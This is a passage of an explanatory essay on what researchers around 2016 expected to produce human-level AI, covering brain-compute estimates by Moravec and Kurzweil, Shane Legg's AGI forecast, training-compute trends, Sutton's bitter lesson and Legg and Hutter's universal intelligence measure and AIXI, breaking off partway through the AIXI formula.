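# What researchers expected around 2016 to produce human-level AI, and how those expectations aged

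## What "human-level AI" meant and where AI stood in 2016

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) means a machine that can do roughly the full range of mental work that people do. Nobody had built one by 2016, and most researchers did not expect one soon. A minority expected one within a few decades, some of them much sooner. Some thought it would come from agents that learn by trial and error, others from a program able to understand and rewrite its own design, and still others from far larger versions of the neural networks already in use. Ten years later, events have tested much of what they expected. Judging the results requires knowing something about how these systems learn and what they could do in 2016.

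### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The idea goes back to the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s. By the 1970s it had lost ground to programs whose rules people wrote by hand, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer. A network consists of simple units, each of which multiplies every number it receives by a parameter, adds up the products and passes on the result, usually after one small further operation. "Deep learning" means stacking these units in many layers. In a network that labels photographs, the inputs are the pixels' brightness values and the outputs are scores for labels such as "dog" and "cat".

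Training sets the parameters. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single parameter, now at 0.5, and should turn the input 2 into 3. It outputs 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4. The slope of that error with respect to the parameter is −8, so raising the parameter slightly lowers the error. With a step size of 0.05, training raises the parameter by 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, to 0.9. The output is then 1.8, and the squared error falls to 1.44. In general, each parameter *w* becomes *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error and η is the step size. A real network repeats this for millions of parameters over many examples.

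"Compute" is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. In a plain network, each parameter requires about one multiplication and one addition per input, so a network with a million parameters takes about two million FLOP to classify one picture. Training roughly triples that, because it also involves calculating how to correct the parameters. Training this network on a million pictures, using each once, therefore takes about six trillion FLOP, and the total grows with the number of parameters and the amount of data.

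One kind of signal that networks can learn from is labels supplied by people. Somebody marks a photograph "dog", and training raises the network's score for "dog" on that photograph. The ImageNet challenge, an annual image-recognition contest, gave every team about 1.2 million hand-labeled photographs in 1,000 categories, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

A network can learn from prediction without people labelling the data. For example, it can practise guessing the last word of "The capital of France is Paris" from the words before it, because the original sentence provides the correct answer. Any page of writing provides hundreds of exercises like this. A network that predicts the next piece of text is called a language model. Training one on a large body of general text before adapting it to a particular job is called pretraining.

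In reinforcement learning, a system learns from reward, a number that measures how well it did. In a video game, the reward might be the score. The system tries moves without being told which are right, and training makes the ones that led to higher scores more likely. The hard part is assigning credit, since points may result from a move made many seconds earlier.

### What AI systems could do in 2016

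Image recognition had improved most visibly. The ImageNet challenge scored programs by "top-5 error", the share of images for which the correct category was not among their five best guesses. The 2010 winner, which did not use deep learning, had an error of 28.2%. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won with 16.4%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision*, and other groups took up the method. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported the 3.57% error that won the 2015 contest, from a set of networks up to 152 layers deep.

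The usual human error rate for comparison, 5.1%, comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), which gave people the same test after they had learned to recognise many of the 1,000 categories. That was the result for one annotator on 1,500 images. A second annotator, on a smaller sample, got 12.0% wrong. People often made mistakes because they didn't know a category existed or because they confused similar ones, such as the contest's 120 kinds of dog. Programs have an advantage in both respects. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first published error rate below the human one, but cautioned that this did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general.

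A similar claim in speech recognition was disputed more sharply. In October 2016, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, by Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft, claimed that their system matched people at transcribing telephone calls between strangers. The system got 5.8% of words wrong, and professional transcribers 5.9%. Within months a competing team rejected the claim in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). They had asked expert transcribers for high-quality work and found a lower human error rate. The Microsoft group's follow-up, *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), gave the rival team's figure as 5.1% on the same recordings and conceded that human accuracy had no fixed value. Both teams agreed that machines had come close to human level, but whether they had reached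 it depended on how carefully the human transcribers worked.

Google replaced its phrase-by-phrase translation system with a neural network. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports roughly 60% fewer errors than the old system on several popular language pairs, and quality approaching that of average bilingual people on some test sets.

These successes took far more experience than a person needs. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. An earlier DeepMind program outscored professional game testers on 47% of a set of Atari video games, but only after hundreds of hours of play. Image classifiers often needed hundreds of examples of a new object, where a person can manage with one. These comparisons come from descriptions of the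 state of the art in the survey questions for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), for which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in May and June 2016. Their list of feats still to come gives a fair picture of what was missing, including writing a short program to sort a list from a specification and a few examples, answering easily searchable questions better than an expert, writing a high-school history essay that would earn high marks and get past plagiarism detectors, and folding laundry as fast as a shop assistant.

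Conversational systems were still weak. *A Neural Conversational Model* (2015) describes a network trained to predict replies. It said it was a lawyer when asked what its job was, and a doctor when asked what it did. The paper attributes this to a simple model and limited data, and notes that the model had no mechanism for keeping a consistent personality.

Everyday reasoning was also beyond the programs of 2016. The computer scientist Hector Levesque had proposed testing it with pairs of sentences such as "The city councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councillors, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Grammar doesn't help, so a reader needs to know something about councils and protests. The first contest to offer a prize for answering such questions took place in New York in 2016. According to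 *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022), a program had to score 90% to win the $25,000, and people had scored 92% on a sample of questions. *Commonsense Knowledge Enhanced Embeddings for Solving Pronoun Disambiguation Problems* (2016), a paper by the leading team, reports that the best entry scored 58.3% and the others between 31.7% and 48.3%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) notes that no system did much better than chance. Networks later reached about 90% on questions of this type, but *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) denied that this demonstrated common sense. The low scores in 2016 were therefore good evidence that programs lacked the ability, but the later high scores were weaker evidence that they had gained it.

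The language systems behind these results were mostly recurrent networks, which process a sentence one piece at a time. The transformer, the network design that underlies current language models, did not exist until June 2017, when *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for translation. Large-scale pretraining became the dominant practice in language processing only around 2018, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Anyone who in 2016 expected bigger networks to reach human level was therefore counting partly on designs that nobody had yet invented. The pseudonymous essayist gwern recalled in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, a draft from about 2019, that nobody thought running a 2016 text network on a million graphics chips would produce general intelligence. In gwern's account, the hope was that further changes to the design,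 together with reinforcement learning, would keep bringing improvements as networks grew.

### Competing definitions

Researchers could dispute what "human level" meant even for transcribing telephone calls, and much more so for thought as a whole. Many who worked towards human-level AI preferred the name artificial general intelligence (AGI), which stresses breadth over skill at one task. The history of chess explains this emphasis. OpenAI (2015) recalled in its founding statement that people had once hoped solving chess would reveal how to build a human-level mind, but the solution turned out to be a search through huge numbers of moves that was of little use elsewhere. The same statement described human-level AI as human performance on "virtually every intellectual task".

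Survey researchers needed wording that respondents could attach a date to, and they used the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defined it as a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Grace and colleagues deliberately chose a stricter definition for their 2016 survey, in which HLMI is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than ...". A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), set a threshold between these two, requiring machines to collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

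People could agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it is human-level AI, because the definitions differ. For example, a machine might do the work of lawyers, accountants, translators, programmers and most other professionals exactly as well as a typical practitioner, but cost twice their salary to run and be unable to control a robot's hands. It would be HLMI by Müller and Bostrom's definition. It would plausibly meet OpenAI's description too, since physical tasks such as folding laundry are hardly intellectual tasks. It would fail the 2016 survey's definition because it is no better than human workers, costs more and cannot do every task. It would also fail the 2019 definition because it only equals the median worker.

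Even small changes in wording affected the answers. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when every *occupation* would be fully automatable, which is logically close to asking about every *task*. The even-odds date was 122 years away for occupations and 45 for tasks. A forecast from this period means little without its author's definition. Some descriptions of AGI did not refer to a single worker. OpenAI co-founder Brockman, in the undated post *The OpenAI Mission*, likened it to "a hyper-effective company".

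### A minority and its institutions

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), written by a seventeen-member panel for Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, reflects the mainstream view at the time. The panel found no "general purpose" AI anywhere. It wrote that each application took years of specialised research and that superhuman robots were not "on the horizon or probably even possible". It also expected some older methods to return as the limits of pure deep learning became clear. In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018), Grosz and Stone, two of the organisers, wrote that general intelligence was "much further from realization" than the specialised systems the panel had studied.

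Research on AGI was a small specialism, as Walsh (2017) pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, while much of the field worked on narrow tasks such as reading mammograms. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) notes that, among the groups Müller and Bostrom polled, those who worked on AGI gave the earliest dates for human-level AI. They differed from their colleagues mainly about timing. The machine learning researchers in the 2016 survey gave even odds of reaching it within 45 years, but only a 10% chance within nine.

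A few organisations did much of the minority's work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. It is best known for the idea of "seed AI", an initial program, perhaps small and below human level, built to understand and improve its own design. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, at first meant to build a seed AI, then turned to the problem of making one safe. DeepMind, founded in London in 2010 and bought by Google in 2014, led research in reinforcement learning.

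OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit with pledges of $1 billion. It later became the laboratory most associated with scaling up neural networks, but it had not yet settled on that approach. OpenAI wrote in its founding statement that AI's surprising history made it hard to predict when human-level AI would arrive, and several of its first researchers specialised in reinforcement learning. Ilya Sutskever, its first research director, later dated the "age of scaling" from 2020, in remarks quoted by the publication Transformer.

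These camps shared people and funders. Sutskever came to OpenAI from Google, as MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) reported, and his name is on DeepMind's AlphaGo paper, which appeared a month after OpenAI's launch. The investor Peter Thiel, one of OpenAI's first donors, had earlier funded both the Singularity Institute and DeepMind.

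## The belief that intelligence is computation and that computing power would keep growing

Most researchers who expected human-level AI within a few decades believed that a computer could do whatever a brain does, and that enough computing power for the job would soon be cheap. The two claims are independent. The brain might be a computer too expensive to match, and cheap computing power would not help if thinking were not computation.

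### Whether a brain does anything a computer could not

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. He showed that a single "universal" machine could imitate any other such machine, given a description of it. Ordinary computers are universal machines with limited memory. If the processes in a brain follow rules that such a machine can carry out, some program would reproduce them. Turing's 1950 essay *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* proposed judging a machine by whether a questioner exchanging typed messages could tell it from a person.

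Functionalism, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam developed in the 1960s, gave this idea a basis in the philosophy of mind. It defines a mental state by its causes and effects, regardless of what the system is made of. Pain, for instance, is the state that injury causes and that makes a creature flinch and want relief. On this view, silicon parts with the same pattern of causes and effects as a brain would have the same mental states. Computationalism adds that the pattern is a computation.

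People who wanted to build human-level AI needed less than this, because they defined their goal by what the machine could do. For example, the Carnegie Mellon University roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, noted that the chess champion Garry Kasparov had sensed an "alien intelligence" in IBM's Deep Blue, while its builders claimed no intelligence for it. Moravec sided with Kasparov because he thought the evidence for a mind lies in "the machine's performance, not its makeup".

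This is why the philosopher John Searle's objection did not trouble them much. In 1980 Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a rulebook to answer questions in Chinese. The answers are good, but the person understands none of them, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Defenders of computationalism reply that the person is only one component, and that the whole system understands. Either way, Searle accepted that the room gives correct answers.

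Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, made the more threatening objection, because he denied that a computer could match human performance. His 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind* relies on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that for any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement that the rules cannot prove. If a mathematician's reasoning amounted to such a set of rules, *F*, Gödel's method would produce a statement *G* that *F* could not prove. Penrose argued that the mathematician can see that *G* is true, so the mathematician's reasoning cannot be *F*. Because this argument works for any *F*, he concluded that mathematical insight is not computation.

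The usual reply is that the mathematician can see only that *G* is true *if F is consistent*. A program working by the rules of *F* can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that *G* is true, the mathematician would also have to know that *F*, a full description of their own reasoning, contains no contradiction, and people have no guarantee of that.

Penrose also needed something in the brain that no computer could simulate, and he looked for it in quantum physics. But an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum system under known quantum mechanics, though often extremely slowly, so Penrose had to suppose that new physics remained to be found. Shane Legg, an AI researcher then at University College London, asked a quantum physicist there about claims of quantum computation in the brain. The physicist answered that the claims depended on assumptions that almost everybody in the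 field believed to be false, as Legg (2009) recounts in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. This is a secondhand account of one unnamed physicist's opinion. But even if the claims were right, known quantum effects would only increase the computing power needed to simulate a brain.

The pseudonymous blogger Al Fin objected to Legg's post on different grounds, writing in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* that human intelligence "is not algorithmic" because the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is complex and often chaotic. However, computers can simulate chaotic systems. A weather program cannot predict exactly where a storm will be in two months, but it can produce storms that behave like real ones. Similarly, an artificial mind need only think as people do, without duplicating a particular person's thoughts. Al Fin accepted that machines might still reach human level algorithmically,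 but expected this to take longer because engineers would have no working example to copy.

### Estimating the brain's computing power

Moravec's 1998 estimate began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it fairly well, and robot vision programs already did a similar job. A human retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, and a vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. So matching the retina takes

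1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). Moravec put the brain at 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together. Simulating every neuron would take more.

Moravec checked his figure for the brain against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS. That is a thirtieth of his figure, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak, since nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a thousandth would have been about as believable.

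The step from retina to brain is also shaky. Moravec scaled by size, but he also reported that the retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain about 100 billion. Scaling by neurons would multiply the retina's 1,000 MIPS by only 1,000, making the estimate a hundred times smaller. Moravec's own estimate had grown by the same factor since the early 1970s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, a later recollection, he recalls comparing the brain's switching operations with those of computer circuits at that time and getting about 10¹² operations per second. People thought even that was horribly pessimistic, because AI researchers' computers ran at 1 MIPS, a million times slower.

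Moravec's best argument was that those slow computers explained why decades of AI research had produced little. Sceptics took the lack of progress to mean that human-level machines were probably centuries away. Moravec replied that computers in general had become 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while those that AI researchers used had stayed at about 1 MIPS because budgets had shrunk and more groups had to share them. He estimated that these researchers had a hundred-millionth of the power needed to match people, so their failure was to be expected. After 1990 the power available to a single AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs that read print and recognised speech started to become useful. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998) gives his conclusion: "The arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power."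 The history fits this account, but it doesn't show that hardware was the only obstacle. Moravec himself observed that the newer programs learned from examples, while older ones had relied on handwritten rules.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil collected several estimates of the brain's computing power in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He adjusted Moravec's retina calculation slightly and again got about 10¹⁴ calculations per second. A program that located sounds as well as a person needed 10¹¹. The brain regions that do this contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which also suggested about 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. A simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, used about 10,000 calculations per second for each neuron, or 10¹⁵ for a brain of 10¹¹ neurons. To be cautious, Kurzweil adopted 10¹⁶. He allowed 10¹⁹ for reproducing a particular person's memories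 and personality, which might require simulating the connections between neurons in detail.

Kurzweil took the agreement between these methods as a sign that they were roughly right, but they all depend on the assumption that the rest of the brain needs about as much computation for its size as the small, fairly well understood region each one measures. If planning or language works very differently from hearing, all the estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

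### How an estimate becomes a date

To turn a brain estimate into a date, a forecaster also needs to know what hardware costs, how fast the price is falling and how much somebody would pay. Grace (2015) listed these ingredients for AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, and still used Moravec's 100 million MIPS as one of the brain estimates. If *C* is the computation per second that a brain requires, *H* is what the chosen budget buys in the starting year, and *d* is the time that hardware takes to double in power for the same money, then

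date = starting year + *d* × log₂(*C* / *H*).

The logarithm counts how many doublings are still to come.

Moravec based his forecast on a computer costing $1,000. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of 100 million MIPS, but he saw no reason to use a twenty-million-dollar machine to do what any person could do. Suppose, as a simplification, that $1,000 bought 500 MIPS in 1998. Computing power at that price then had to grow by a factor of 200,000, or 17.6 doublings. At 18 months per doubling, that takes about 26 years and ends in 2024, which matches Moravec's own forecast of the 2020s.

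The table repeats the calculation for other brain estimates and for Moravec's doubling times: 24 months after the Second World War, 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s.

| Brain estimate (calculations per second) | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2012 | 2019 | 2027 |
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
| 10¹⁵ | 2019 | 2029 | 2040 |
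| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil) | 2022 | 2034 | 2047 |
| 10¹⁹ (Kurzweil, detailed simulation) | 2032 | 2049 | 2066 |

A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, so a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by 3.3 years if the doubling time is one year, five if it is 18 months and 6.6 if it is two years. The method was attractive because a forecaster could be badly wrong about the brain and still get roughly the right decade. Kurzweil, who expected the doubling time to keep shrinking, calculated that even a thousandfold error would delay the date by only about eight years.

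The date depends much more on the speed of hardware progress. With Moravec's brain estimate, lengthening the doubling time from 12 months to 24 delays the date by about 17 years. Moravec expected the pace to hold or quicken. He pointed out that in the mid-1970s experienced engineers had predicted, for good technical reasons, that chip progress would end, and that the industry had solved every problem they named. He thought the similar warnings of 1996 would also prove wrong.

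Extrapolating the growth of computing power can at best predict when the hardware will be ready. In *Merging of Mind and Machine*, published in Scientific American, Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's processing power by around 2020, but the software for intelligence to be largely mastered only by 2029. He expected that software to come from studying the brain, helped by rapidly improving scanners. His more famous date, 2045, is for what he called the Singularity, an enormous expansion of intelligence as people merge with their machines. According to AI Impacts' reconstruction, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he based that date on a further extrapolation that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy as much computation as all living human brains perform.

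In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the software half of Kurzweil's forecast. According to *Singularity Indicators*, an online diary that followed the debate, they argued that human-level AI was too complex to arrive on his timetable. The diary describes Kurzweil's reply as convincing. But the hardware trend doesn't measure how hard the software is, and Kurzweil's extra decade was a different kind of judgement from his calculations about chips.

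### Shane Legg's forecast

Legg faced the same gap between hardware and software, and responded with a range of dates. He finished a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008 and co-founded DeepMind in 2010. When he posted his forecast on 7 December 2009, he had been predicting for ten years that roughly human-level AGI would arrive in 2025. He still considered 2025 the most likely year, but his average was 2028 because he gave some weight to the 2030s. He was 90% confident that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036.

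Legg began the post with hardware, expecting the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10¹⁸ floating-point operations per second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. When a reader objected that the brain runs on only 30 watts, he replied that chips could move toward that efficiency by running more slowly in parallel. If power use rises with the square of a processor's speed, a hundred processors at a tenth of the speed use the same power as one processor at full speed and do ten times the work.

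He concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle, and that "the main question is whether we can find the right algorithms". Here he relied on neuroscientists' finding that the brain uses a form of reinforcement learning, and he thought they would fully understand this mechanism within a decade. He did not expect them to explain the cortex soon enough to help, but guessed that machine learning would produce a substitute within ten years, perhaps from deep belief networks, an early type of deep neural network.

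One reader, Carl Shulman, objected that 90% confidence in such a narrow range required an explanation of why other well-informed people disagreed. He gave the example of Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT expert in both AI and the brain sciences, who disagreed strongly. Legg replied that few people followed both theoretical neuroscience and the prospects for AGI, and that those he had asked gave estimates similar to his, though he admitted his sample was probably biased. Shulman's criticism was fair. The hardware trend was public knowledge, so the narrowness of Legg's range had to come from his guess about algorithms, on which the experts were divided.

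On 31 December 2011 Legg wrote that he was leaving the prediction unchanged, provided that nothing like a nuclear war intervened. He described it as a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. He also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" by the end of 2019. This system would have basic vision, hearing, movement control and language, essentially all of it learned, and could solve a range of simple problems, including some new to it.

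A log-normal curve describes a quantity that is always positive, here the number of years to wait, and has a long tail towards large values. The tail pulls the mean later than the mode, which is the single most likely value. The median, with half the probability on either side, falls between them:

median wait = (mode × mean²)^(1/3).

Legg did not give the curve a starting point. If it starts at the 2011 post, the mode is about 13 years away and the mean about 16, so the median is (13 × 16²)^(1/3) ≈ 14.9 years away. That means a 50% chance by about 2027. Starting from the 2009 post gives almost the same date.

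Legg's 2011 post gave 2028 as the mean date for AGI, and its curve puts the chance by then slightly above 50%. Later accounts often say he gave a 50% chance by 2028. Lifeboat Foundation's *Google AI Chief Says There's a 50% Chance We'll Hit AGI* attributes that figure to the post and reports that he had repeated it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He did give 2028 as his 50% date in a separate 2011 interview, along with 10% by 2018 and 90% by 2050. The 90% date reflects much more doubt than the post's curve, which reaches 90% by about 2036.

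Legg restated the forecast on Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025. He thought AGI was one to five years away, and probably about two, according to *Shane Legg* in Frontier Voices, an archive of statements by people in AI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* explains that by "minimal AGI" he now meant an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers everything human minds can achieve, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. He also suggested a test for AGI. A system should first pass all the typical human tasks, and then teams with full access to it should search for months and fail to find a weak point.

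The forecast date barely changed in sixteen years, but the definition became more exact. In the early posts, the forecast was only for "roughly human level", which could mean minimal AGI or something more demanding. If a machine arrived in 2028 that matched an ordinary person but not a great scientist, the recent forecast would be correct, but people could still dispute whether the original one was.

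### Measuring the growth in training

Moravec and Kurzweil asked how much computing power a finished mind would need to run. They paid less attention to how much training one would take, although Moravec expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own, then copy the results. The 2020 "biological anchors" forecast extended the brain-based method to training.

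OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) measured how much computation developers used to train well-known systems. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet to the Go program AlphaGo Zero in late 2017. Doubling every two years, the pace usually associated with Moore's law, would have produced a sevenfold increase. According to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, OpenAI originally gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and compared it with an 18-month Moore's law.

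OpenAI used two methods of estimating compute. When a paper described its network in enough detail, the analysts counted operations. AlexNet requires about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs per image, and its training went through 1.2 million images 90 times. Each pair counts as two operations, and training triples the total, so

0.75 billion × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

For papers without such details, the analysts multiplied the number of chips by their top speed and the training time, then assumed the chips did useful work about a third of the time. AlexNet trained on two graphics chips for five to six days, so this method also gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, an error that hardly matters when the trend is a 300,000-fold increase.

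Moravec had relied on chips improving. They had improved, but most of this growth came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and paying for them. It could grow faster than Moore's law only while budgets kept rising. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued that experiments would soon become unaffordable if the trend continued. A rough calculation supports him. OpenAI believed that the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, and that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware in total. If the cost started at $5 million and chips halved in price every two years, the hardware for the largest run would cost $1 trillion after about six years. OpenAI claimed only that it would be a mistake to feel sure the trend would stop in the short term. Training compute did keep growing after 2018, but more slowly.

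### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods able to use more computation had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of a subject. He attributed this to the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to plan as though their computers will stay the same, and building in expert knowledge is then one of the few ways to improve a program. This does help at first, but in slightly more time than a typical project takes, computation becomes far cheaper, and a simpler method that can use the extra computation overtakes the handcrafted one.

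His examples run from chess to image recognition. In chess, deep search beat programs designed around human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, where programs also learned from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem able to use unlimited computation. He found the lesson bitter because each success defeated an approach that researchers had preferred.

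Six days later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* that people still put a great deal of design work into systems that supposedly learn for themselves. Sutton wrote that modern vision networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariance, but convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector all over an image, is itself a human idea about pictures. Sutton also chose his examples to illustrate a pattern and did not count the cases where extra computation had achieved little. His essay is good evidence about which kinds of method to prefer, but it gives no date for human-level AI.

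### Why the premise left the method open

If intelligence is computation and computing power keeps growing, then some program could produce human-level AI, and somebody will be able to afford to run it. This doesn't settle how to find that program. Kurzweil expected to learn it from the brain. Legg wanted to combine hints from neuroscience with reinforcement learning and deep networks. Sutton argued against writing human knowledge into a machine by hand, but his argument left many kinds of search and learning to choose from.

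Cheaper computation also helped every camp. A reinforcement learning agent could practise for longer, and a neural network could have more parameters and train on more data. People who hoped to build a seed AI could benefit too because, as Legg pointed out, more computing power makes it easier to search for good algorithms, and those algorithms don't need to be as efficient.

The record up to 2018 did not make the choice obvious either. The systems in OpenAI's analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, learned from labelled photographs, translated sentences and games, and the training runs that used the most compute were for Go programs trained by reinforcement learning. The appendix separately lists important results that had needed little compute. The transformer, introduced in a 2017 paper, is on that list, with roughly 1/900 of the compute that OpenAI estimated for Google's neural translation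 system.

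## The case for reinforcement learning agents

The DeepMind researchers who built the most compute-intensive Go programs saw the game as practice for a much broader problem. They understood intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments, and they planned to produce it by training agents in increasingly rich ones. An agent is any system that receives observations and chooses actions, and its environment is everything it acts on, such as a board game, a web browser or a kitchen.

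### A score for any agent

Before co-founding DeepMind, Legg expressed this idea mathematically with Marcus Hutter, his doctoral supervisor. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared many definitions of intelligence from psychology and AI and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

To test that ability, somebody has to tell the agent its goal, and Legg and Hutter didn't want to assume that every machine understands language. They borrowed a method from animal training. A dog trainer gives a treat after the right behaviour, and the dog works out the trick. In the same way, the environment sends the agent a reward along with each observation. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, but whoever designs the environment can attach the reward to winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else.

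In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will show when two 50-cent coins land, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the best plan is to guess "one" in every round. Now suppose each coin lands heads 80% of the time. Guessing "two" would then be right 64% of the time and guessing "one" only 32%. An agent that always guesses "one" does well with fair coins and badly with biased ones, while an agent that keeps count and adjusts does well with both. Legg and Hutter wanted a score that would rank the adaptable agent higher. Their formula is

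Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action in light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in light of the same history.
- E contains every environment whose rule a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
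- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity. Some weighting is unavoidable because E is infinite and its members cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 as its first four terms, but its fifth is 58. An intelligence test marks 10 as correct, so it already rewards a preference for simplicity.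 *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

The weights have a large effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a simple button-pressing game has a complexity of 10 bits and chess has 1,000. A crude learner that collects a tenth of the possible reward in the button game gains 0.1 × 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.0001. A perfect chess program that fails at everything else gains 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. Without using numbers, Legg and Hutter likewise ranked an agent that merely records which actions have brought reward above Deep Blue, which could only play chess.

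But the same arithmetic means that nearly all of an agent's score comes from very simple environments, and skill at medicine or engineering hardly counts. The score also depends on the choice of reference computer. Legg and Hutter noted that changing it adds at most a fixed number of bits to any environment's complexity, and that this number is small for reasonable computers, but a difference of only 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. They also didn't know how a person would score, and suggested that some learning programs might not be far behind. So researchers can use the measure as a goal to work toward, but not to tell whether an agent has reached human level.

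### The best possible agent

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score in 2000. Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, joined two older theories. Decision theory identifies the best action for an agent that knows how likely each outcome is. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, supplies the probabilities when the agent doesn't know them. Hutter called the result AIXI. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its rule for choosing an action in one line:

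aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)).

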